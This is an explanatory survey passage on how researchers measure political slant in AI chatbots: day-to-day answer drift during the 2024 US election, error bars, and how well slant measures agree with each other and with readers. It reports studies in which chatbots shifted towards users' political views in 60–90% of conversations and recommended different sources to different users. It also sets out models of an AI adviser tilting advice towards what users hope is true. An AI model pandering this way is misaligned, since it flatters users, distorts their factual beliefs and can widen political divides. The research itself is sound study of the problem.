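A company can change a chatbot at any time, whereas a newspaper's 2005 articles stay the same. To track such changes, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election Season*, asked 12 models the same questions almost every day from July 23 to November 12, 2024. The researchers, at MIT and Stanford, wrote 573 questions and asked each in 22 versions. They collected more than 16 million answers, according to Kulp (2025), in *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses*. All the models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, date from before July 2024.

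Software converted each answer into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The researchers then measured how far each day's embedding **u** was from the average embedding **v** for the same question:

cosine distance = 1 − (**u** · **v**) / (|**u**| |**v**|)

The distance is 0 if the two lists point in the same direction. For several models, it jumped on particular days and then stayed at a new level. GPT-4o's answers changed around October 2, when OpenAI replaced the version behind that name with a newer one. Answers from several Claude and GPT models changed on September 3, and Cen and colleagues could not identify a cause. These included Claude 3.5 Sonnet, even though the researchers were requesting a fixed version dated June 2024. Two competitors are unlikely to update their models on the same day. The study also switched to a different Perplexity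 model that day, so the researchers' own software may have changed instead.

Cosine distance shows that the text changed, but not whether it moved left or right. Before September 3, Claude 3.5 Sonnet typically declined to forecast the vote by saying that an accurate prediction was impossible. Afterwards it tended to apologise first, which hardly matters politically. A more relevant change came on September 24, when the model, asked to predict how voters would rate Kamala Harris, stopped mentioning her "net unfavorable rating" and instead mentioned "the challenges she faces in public perception". To find out whether many such changes add up to a change in slant, one would have to score the old and new answers with one of the measures described earlier.

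Answers also varied from day to day, even at a temperature of zero and without web access, but showed no lasting change. When the researchers asked Gemini 1.0 Pro for recent stories that might affect Joe Biden's campaign, one answer discussed his approval ratings and an investigation into his son, while a later one discussed classified documents, his age and inflation. In a newspaper, this difference would look like a change in editorial judgment.

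Some apparent changes came from the study's set-up. To save money, the researchers cut off every answer after 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words. Many answers from models with web search ended before their main point, which made them look more alike than they were. GPT-4o with search seemed to change in mid-October, but cut-off answers also became more common around that time, which could explain the apparent change.

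### The user's apparent politics

In some versions of the questions, Cen and colleagues added a statement about the user, such as "I am a Democrat" or "I am Hispanic". All the models they analysed responded to these statements to some extent. Gemini 1.0 Pro was the most sensitive overall, while GPT-4o reacted mainly to the user's party.

The differences could be subtle. When the researchers asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet about the healthcare debate, the answer for a self-described Republican concentrated on Republican priorities, including lower costs, health savings accounts and limits on lawsuits. The answer for a Democrat described both parties' positions and included the point that a public insurance plan for everyone had gained support among progressives. The two answers covered similar topics, but in a different order and with different emphasis.

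Few people state their party before asking a question. In *AI Pandering*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots adapt to politics that users reveal only through what they say. In January and February 2026, they had a language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, play users who talked to ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety. The model played five political characters, from a populist on the right to an anti-establishment progressive on the left, each in a confrontational, a curious and a sympathetic tone. The researchers ran every combination 100 times.

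The chatbots recommended different news sources to different characters and expressed different degrees of confidence in the same facts. In 60–90% of conversations, they moved towards the user's initial view. The shift appeared quickly and was strongest for the most extreme characters. Some chatbot answers encouraged users to act on their views in the real world.

These conversations were a demanding test because the simulated users were told to persuade the chatbot, arguing one point at a time until they succeeded or gave up, and then to end with a codeword. A chatbot might therefore have shifted its position because it picked up on the user's politics or because it gave in to repeated argument. A comparison with users who hold the same views but only ask questions would help separate these explanations. The curious characters partly provide that comparison, but they were also trying to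 win the argument.

A chatbot that adapts its slant to each user can look neutral on average. If its answers score −0.4 for liberals and +0.4 for conservatives, the average in an audit with equal numbers of each will be zero. An audit that uses a blank account and reveals nothing about the user could also miss the slant. Bisbee and colleagues found that the recommended sources depend on who seems to be asking, so citation counts have the same weakness.

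### Slanting towards one reader at a time

Gentzkow and Shapiro found that newspapers' slant follows the politics of their readers. A newspaper has to choose one slant for a whole city, and anyone can buy a copy and check it. A chatbot can adapt its slant to each user, in conversations that nobody else sees.

A model in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) shows when this would push people apart. Two users start with different estimates of some quantity, such as the cost of a policy. An AI adviser has evidence about the true value, but shifts its message by an amount β towards each user's side. Each user expects a shift of β̂, subtracts it, and gives the corrected message a weight of *w* and her own estimate a weight of 1 − *w*. If the estimates were originally Δ apart, the average gap after the advice is

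(1 − *w*)Δ + 2*w*(β − β̂)

Suppose the users start 10 points apart, *w* is 0.5, and the adviser shifts its message by 3 points. Users who expect the shift end up 5 points apart. Users who expect no shift end up 8 points apart, so the advice still brings them closer together, but by less. If the shift is 6 points and users expect none, they end up 11 points apart, which is further than they started.

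In this model, users who correctly anticipate the shift lose nothing. Egorov and Sonin (2026) are less optimistic in *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*. Their AI also has more information than the user, and its objective rewards both accuracy and how well off the user thinks she is, which gives it an incentive to tilt its advice towards what she would like to believe. Experienced users can allow for the predictable part of the tilt, but they still learn less because the advice varies less with the facts. Users who underestimate the tilt mistake it for information, and their political preferences then distort their factual beliefs.

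Their theory also separates what a user wants to be true from what she already believes, which political labels usually combine. The distortion is smaller when the two match and does the most damage when they differ. Someone who supports a higher minimum wage but suspects that it will eliminate many jobs is therefore at more risk than someone who supports it and thinks it is harmless.

This distinction gives researchers a new kind of test. The direct way to measure whether advice responds to the facts would be to change the facts, but nobody can change the true effect of a minimum wage for the sake of an experiment. Egorov and Sonin show that researchers can instead vary the user's stated preferences and prior beliefs independently. A simplified linear version shows why this can work. Let *F* be the true number of jobs lost, *B* the number the user expects and *H* the number she hopes for,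 and suppose

advice = *rF* + *aB* + *cH*

If all three numbers were 10,000 higher, sensible advice would also be 10,000 higher, so the weights must add up to 1. The responsiveness to the facts is then

*r* = 1 − *a* − *c*

The researcher can find *a*, *c* and *r* without knowing the true number of jobs. The researcher first changes only the number the user says she expects, from 20,000 to 30,000. If the chatbot's estimate rises by 2,000, *a* is 0.2. Next, the researcher raises only the number the user says she hopes for, also by 10,000. If the estimate rises by 3,000, *c* is 0.3. That leaves 0.5 for *r*, so the estimate would rise by only 5,000 if the true number were 10,000 higher.

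Real chatbots' responses may not follow a straight line, and a hope is harder to express as a number than an expectation. A chatbot might also infer a user's hopes from their expectations, or the reverse. A user who expects large job losses may sound like a conservative who opposes the policy, so each prompt should state both the belief and the preference. *AI Pandering* could not separate the two because each simulated user's values and factual beliefs were set together. A follow-up could include users who want fewer immigrants but believe that immigration raises wages, and users who want more immigrants but believe that it lowers wages.

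### What a study should report

Readers can judge a slant score only if they know which prompts produced it. Researchers should publish the full set of prompts, explain where the prompts came from, and give each topic's weight and average score. If the prompts come from real conversations, researchers should also explain how they selected and edited them.

As with citations, using a wide range of prompts matters more than collecting repeated answers to each one. Röttger and colleagues found that about 250 templates gave almost the same results as 1,000, and that one answer per prompt was nearly as good as five. With so many different prompts, the randomness in the answers mostly averaged out. A study with only 30 prompts needs repeated answers more, but its greater problem is that another 30 prompts might give a different result.

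The error bars should reflect this. Suppose a study has 30 prompts and 100 answers to each. The average score varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.3, and answers to the same prompt vary around their average with a standard deviation of 0.2. Treating all 3,000 answers as independent gives a standard error of

√[(0.3² + 0.2²) / 3,000] ≈ 0.007

Grouping the answers by prompt gives

√(0.3² / 30 + 0.2² / 3,000) ≈ 0.055

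The second figure is about eight times as large and is the right one for a claim about how a model writes on politics in general. The error bar for a claim about these exact 30 prompts can be much smaller, because only the randomness of the answers matters. When two models receive the same prompts, researchers should calculate the difference for each prompt and average those differences, since some prompts push both models in the same direction.

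Poudel and Weninger accounted for this grouping by giving each query its own starting level in their statistical model. Cen and colleagues faced a similar problem because the answers they collected were often nearly identical from one day to the next. Counting each day as new evidence would have made their error bars too small.

A study should report both the mean and the spread of the scores, broken down by topic, wording and type of user. Researchers should also run some prompts with no information about the user, to show how much that information changes the answers.

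Settings also affect the score, so a study should report the model's exact version, the test dates, the temperature, any length limit, and whether the researchers used the public chatbot or the developer API. Companies often add instructions and safeguards to the chatbot that the API lacks. The study should also print its system instructions in full, since a prompt can move many models towards a more neutral stance, as Harrison reports.

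Finally, researchers should report whether the model could search the web and, if possible, give results with search on and off. For example, in the last week of Japan's February 2026 election, one team asked five models from three companies which party a voter with given policy views should support. For voters on the left, the models overwhelmingly recommended the Japanese Communist Party. According to Stanford APARC, a research centre on Asia, the team thinks the information the models could retrieve may have shaped this advice as much as their training did. If so, a score from such a test would partly reflect which Japanese political pages AI systems could access that week.

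## Do the measures agree with each other and with human readers?

Researchers can check a measure of slant by comparing its scores with those of other measures, by testing it on texts whose slant they already know, and by applying it to a kind of text it was not designed for. Most of these checks use a correlation, *r*, which is 1 if two sets of scores lie on a rising straight line, 0 if they have no linear relationship, and −1 if they lie on a falling straight line. A high correlation means that two measures order texts in a similar way. It doesn't show that they share a baseline, because adding ten points to every score from one measure leaves *r* unchanged.

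### Six newspapers

Only six newspapers have both a citation score from Groseclose and Milyo and a phrase score from Gentzkow and Shapiro: the Los Angeles Times, the New York Times, USA Today, the Washington Post, the Washington Times and the Wall Street Journal. Groseclose cited the agreement between the two sets of scores in defence of his method, but Nyhan found that it depends on which newspapers one includes.

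| Newspapers compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.36 |
| Five, without the Wall Street Journal | 0.94 |
| Five, without the Washington Times | −0.90 |

Four of the newspapers have similar scores, so the correlation among five depends mostly on which newspaper is the fifth. With the Washington Times, the correlation is 0.94 because both methods place it to the right of the other four. With the Wall Street Journal, it is −0.90 because the Journal has the most liberal citation score but a comparatively conservative phrase score.

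Statistical error bars don't solve the problem. The usual method converts *r* to

*z* = ½ ln[(1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*)]

which has a standard error of 1/√(*n* − 3) for *n* newspapers. For all six newspapers, the 95% range for *r* runs from −0.64 to 0.91, so the data are compatible with strong agreement, no agreement or considerable disagreement. For the two groups of five, the ranges are 0.34 to nearly 1 and −0.99 to −0.09. They don't overlap, although the groups share four newspapers. The method assumes a random sample, and choosing which newspaper to drop after seeing the scores breaks that assumption. About 30 newspapers would be needed to distinguish a correlation of 0.36 from zero.

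Groseclose left out the Journal because he suspected that Gentzkow and Shapiro's automated search had picked up articles from its conservative opinion pages. Later evidence suggests that opinion articles don't fully explain the discrepancy. Boxell and colleagues used a scale from 0 (liberal) to 1 (conservative) to score articles from 2013 to 2018 that a commercial archive had labelled as news. The Journal averaged 0.44, the highest of seven large newspapers, compared with 0.40 for USA Today and 0.26 for the New York Times. The Journal may have changed since 2002, but its news articles seem to resemble conservative writing more than its citations suggested.

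Measures of sources and measures of language can also show the same outlet moving in different directions over time. Kim, Lelkes and McCrain scored American cable channels by the campaign donations of their guests. By that measure, Fox News, CNN and MSNBC all moved right after the 2016 election and left after the 2018 midterms. Dutta and colleagues had GPT-4o score what people said on air, and found that only Fox moved right after 2016, while CNN and MSNBC moved sharply left. Both results could be correct, because channels had a reason to invite more Republicans after the party won the White House, and a host can criticise a guest's party throughout an interview. Similarly, a chatbot could cite more conservative sources while writing less favourably about conservatives.

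### Whole outlets and single passages

In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, Rozado tested his phrase score on a million news articles published by 48 outlets between 2017 and 2023. He grouped the articles by outlet and year and compared each group's score with the outlet's rating on AllSides' five-category scale from left to right. The correlation was 0.80.

This is good evidence that the phrases can separate left-leaning outlets from right-leaning ones. But one outlet observed in seven years provides much less information than seven different outlets, so the effective sample size is closer to 48 than to the number of groups.

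The correlation would probably also be lower for chatbots, because they differ less from one another than these outlets do. If *T* is the standard deviation of the true slants and *N* is that of the errors, the correlation between scores and true slants is

*r* = *T* / √(*T*² + *N*²)

A correlation of 0.80 means that *N* is 0.75 times *T*. If chatbots' true slants were a third as spread out and the errors stayed the same size, the correlation would fall to 0.41. The same phrase list could then reliably distinguish a conservative website from a liberal one but often rank two chatbots in the wrong order.

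Gentzkow and Shapiro's index may have done less well on newspapers for a similar reason. According to Dutta and colleagues, it had a correlation of 0.40 with ratings from the website Mondo Times, even among newspapers that used the phrases at least 25,000 times. Most of those newspapers presumably differed less in slant than the outlets at the two ends of AllSides' scale.

The phrase model in the television study had a correlation of only 0.225 with human ratings, far below Rozado's 0.80. A major difference is that Rozado scored a year of articles at a time, while the television study scored single passages of about 800 words. Chance strongly affects which phrases a single passage contains, but tends to cancel out over many passages. If a single passage's score has a correlation of *r* with the outlet's true slant, and the errors are independent, the average of *k* passages has a correlation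 of

*r*ₖ = √{*k r*² / [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*²]}

If the correlation for a single passage is 0.225, the correlation for an average over 33 passages would be 0.80, and for an average over 100 it would be 0.92. The television study shows the same effect with a different measure. To save money, the researchers trained a small neural network to imitate GPT-4o's scores. Its correlation with those scores was 0.896 for single segments and 0.976 for whole episodes of about nine segments. The formula predicts 0.99 for whole episodes, so errors within an episode are apparently not quite independent.

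Averaging removes only errors that vary from passage to passage. If a congressional phrase has a different meaning on television, the score of every segment that contains it will be wrong in the same direction. The two correlations are therefore compatible, but that doesn't mean the phrase model would rank television channels well.

The model's fall from 0.85 on congressional speech to 0.225 on television is also hard to interpret because both the kind of text and the amount changed. Each legislator's score summarised all of that person's speeches from two years, whereas the television passages were short. Length can't fully explain the fall, because the method that compared cable segments with broadcast news reached 0.82 on equally short passages. On a second set of human-labelled segments, the congressional model's correlation was even lower, at 0.119, compared with 0.796 for GPT-4o.

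Reddit comments are even shorter. Wang and colleagues describe the correlations between their phrase scores and seven machine-learning classifiers as positive but modest, and the highest was only about 0.03.

Averaging an author's phrase scores would help little, because the average author in the data wrote only about 21 posts and comments. If the best of the seven classifiers measured slant perfectly, an average over 21 comments would have a correlation of about 0.14 with true slant, and reaching 0.80 would take about 1,800 comments. The classifiers also make mistakes, so the phrase scores may be better than these figures suggest. But the result gives no reason to trust the scores, and the study used such averages to classify authors as liberal or conservative.

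### How closely readers agree

Human readers also disagree with each other, which limits how well any measure can match them. Boxell and colleagues compared three automatic measures with Budak and colleagues' ratings of 5,673 political news articles. For each article, they used the rating from the reader who could not see the outlet's name.

| Compared with one reader's rating | Correlation | Share of variation explained |
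|---|---|---|
| Phrase-based classifier | 0.12 | 1.3% |
| FastText, a simple text classifier | 0.19 | 3.5% |
| RoBERTa, which takes context into account | 0.29 | 8.4% |
| A second reader, who could see the outlet's name | 0.39 | 15.1% |

The researchers trained the phrase-based classifier on news articles that politicians had shared rather than on speeches in Congress. Its scores still agreed poorly with readers' judgments, so a more suitable reference text does not by itself make phrase counts reliable for single articles. The phrase score added almost no information beyond RoBERTa's score.

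The table understates the accuracy of all three automatic measures. If both readers are equally accurate and make independent errors, the correlation between one reader and the average of a very large panel is the square root of 0.39, or 0.62. Dividing a measure's correlation in the table by 0.62 estimates its correlation with the panel, which is 0.47 for RoBERTa and 0.19 for the phrase-based classifier. These estimates are only approximate, since seeing an outlet's name may change how someone reads an article.

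In the television study, three trained assistants agreed closely with one another, and GPT-4o's scores correlated at 0.92 with their average rating. Its scores matched individual assistants' ratings about as well as those ratings matched each other. GPT-4o did equally well on segments broadcast after its training data ended, so its scores probably did not depend only on text about the programmes in that data.

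But the test segments were unusually varied, because Dutta and colleagues sampled them evenly across GPT-4o's own scores. Strongly partisan segments were therefore much more common than on television as a whole, which makes it easier for judges to agree. Most of Budak and colleagues' articles, by contrast, were close to neutral, and their raters were people recruited online. GPT-4o's 0.92 and RoBERTa's 0.29 therefore don't show how much better GPT-4o is. To measure that, both models would have to score the same texts and be compared with the same readers.

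Scores from four other models also matched the assistants' ratings well, explaining 75% to 84% of the variation. But compared with GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast gave more extreme scores on both sides, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite stayed nearer the centre, and Llama 4 Scout's scores were slightly further left. A researcher who changed the model used for rating between two elections could mistake such a difference for a change in the news.

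### The same models under four measures

Rozado applied three other measures to the models whose phrases he had counted. GPT-4o-mini labelled each policy recommendation left-leaning (−1), centrist (0) or right-leaning (+1). It also labelled the models' descriptions of 290 public figures as negative, neutral or positive, and Rozado compared the averages for figures on the left and the right. Finally, he gave each model the Political Compass Test and two similar quizzes ten times each, rescaled the results to a common range and averaged them.

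| Measure | Chat models | Base models |
|---|---|---|
| Partisan phrases | Closer to Democrats | Slightly closer to Democrats |
| Policy recommendations | Mostly left-leaning | Mostly left-leaning, but generally less so |
| Sentiment towards public figures | More positive about the left | Slightly more positive about the left |
| Three questionnaires | Left of centre on average | Close to the centre |

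The deliberately slanted LeftwingGPT and RightwingGPT provide a test with known answers. All four measures put both models on the intended side, although the phrase count only barely did so for RightwingGPT. The classifier that Boxell and colleagues trained passed a similar test, scoring opinion articles by Republican presidential candidates further right than those by Democratic candidates in both the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal. These tests are useful for catching gross errors, but they are easy, and a measure that passes them may still fail to detect a slight slant.

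The measures disagree about base models, which the questionnaires place near the centre and the other measures place slightly to the left. Rozado suggests that incoherent answers add noise to the questionnaire results. To reduce this, he began the prompts for base models with several neutral questions and answers, so that the models would continue the pattern. If many of their answers were still close to random, left-wing and right-wing choices would largely cancel out and hide a real lean.

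The error could also lie in the other measures. Democrats' phrases may be more common in ordinary English, GPT-4o-mini's ratings may misplace the political centre, and the left-leaning public figures may have received better publicity for reasons other than politics.

### Averaging the scores

Rozado combined the four measures into one ranking. He first standardised the scores on each measure:

*z* = (*x* − μ) / σ

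Here *x* is a model's score, μ is the average score and σ is the standard deviation. He then averaged each model's four *z* values. Of the 20 chat models, Google's Gemma 1.1 2B ranked as the least slanted, followed by xAI's Grok Beta. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash ranked as the most slanted, followed by Gemini 1.5 Pro. Even the least slanted chat models leaned moderately left.

Standardising puts measures with different units on one scale, but a *z*-score of zero then marks the average of the models tested, which may be far from neutral. The evidence that chat models lean left therefore has to come from the unstandardised scores.

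The method also gives every measure equal influence, however noisy it is. Suppose three models score −0.30, −0.31 and −0.32 on one measure, and −0.10, −0.30 and −0.50 on another. Standardising turns both sets into +1.22, 0 and −1.22. The tiny differences on the first measure now count as much as the large differences on the second, even if they are due to chance.

An average is most useful when the measures make unrelated errors. If each of four measures has an error with standard deviation σₑ, and *c* is the correlation between any two of those errors, the error of the average has standard deviation

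σₑ√[(1 + 3*c*) / 4]

This is 50% of σₑ if the errors are unrelated, but 79% if *c* is 0.5. Rozado's measures probably share errors. The phrase count uses the same texts as the labels for policy recommendations and sentiment, so an unusual prompt could affect all three. GPT-4o-mini produced both sets of labels, so any political lean it has could affect both.

Rozado doesn't report how strongly the four measures correlate across the chat models. The average is a sensible summary if the measures rank the models similarly. Otherwise, a model's position depends on which measures are included, and two models with the same average could be slanted in quite different ways. Rozado acknowledges that a different mix of measures might produce a different ranking.

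Smaller models also tend to rank as less slanted than larger ones in the same family, a pattern that could come from noise. Model names often give the size in billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Among Meta's Llama 2 models, the 7B version ranks fourth, the 13B ninth and the 70B eleventh. The smaller version also ranks as less slanted for Llama 3 (twelfth and fourteenth) and Gemma 1.1 (first and sixteenth). Smaller models may really be less slanted, but they may also write less coherently, which would pull their scores towards the centre. The base models, which often write incoherently, all scored as less slanted than Gemma 1.1 2B. Claude 3 is an exception to the pattern, with Opus ranking as less slanted than the smaller Haiku.

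The measures' agreement on the direction of slant is therefore more convincing than the order in which they rank the models. It is still weaker evidence than four independent confirmations would be, because the measures share texts and a judge.

### Different verdicts on the same model

Studies have reached very different conclusions about Grok.

| Version of Grok | What the researchers scored | Result |
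|---|---|---|
| Grok Beta | Rozado's four measures combined | Second least slanted of 20 chat models, but left of centre |
| Available in late summer 2025 | American readers' ratings, collected by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall | Furthest left |
| Grok 4 (2025) | Anthropic's paired prompts | 96% even-handed |
| Grok 4.3 (2026) | The same prompts, used by Phan and colleagues | 53% even-handed |
| Grok 4.3 (2026) | Arguments in short answers to the Washington Post | 40% left only, 33% right only |
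| Grok 4.3 (2026) | Swedish writing tasks, by Bruinsma and colleagues | About as close to the centre-right Moderates as to the centre-left Social Democrats |

Part of the disagreement comes from different baselines. Dutta and colleagues write that earlier studies describe Grok as conservative relative to other models, which is compatible with Rozado's finding that Grok Beta leaned left. If three models score −0.5, −0.4 and −0.1, the last is the most conservative but still left of zero. The kind of text also matters. One of the works that Dutta and colleagues cite for Grok's relative conservatism compares Grokipedia with Wikipedia and does not test the chatbot's answers.

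The two results on Anthropic's prompts have the same baseline but come from different versions of Grok and different model judges. Researchers could separate the effects of these two differences by having both judges grade the answers of both versions.

The conflict between readers and Rozado's ranking is harder to explain. Rozado and the readers both found a lean to the left, but Grok was near one end of his ranking and at the opposite end of theirs. The two studies differed in versions, prompts and competing models, as well as in measures.

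Google's models have the opposite record. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Flash were the most slanted chat models in Rozado's ranking, but readers in 2025 rated Google's models as close to neutral. In 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides in 93% of its answers to the Washington Post. Google may have made its newer models more balanced. But Rozado's ranking also put two versions of Gemma 1.1 in first and sixteenth place, so we can't reliably infer a model's slant from the company that made it.

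Rozado has published the models' responses along with the automatic labels, so researchers could show readers the same texts he scored. Any disagreement would then have to come from the measures, because the model version and prompts would be identical.
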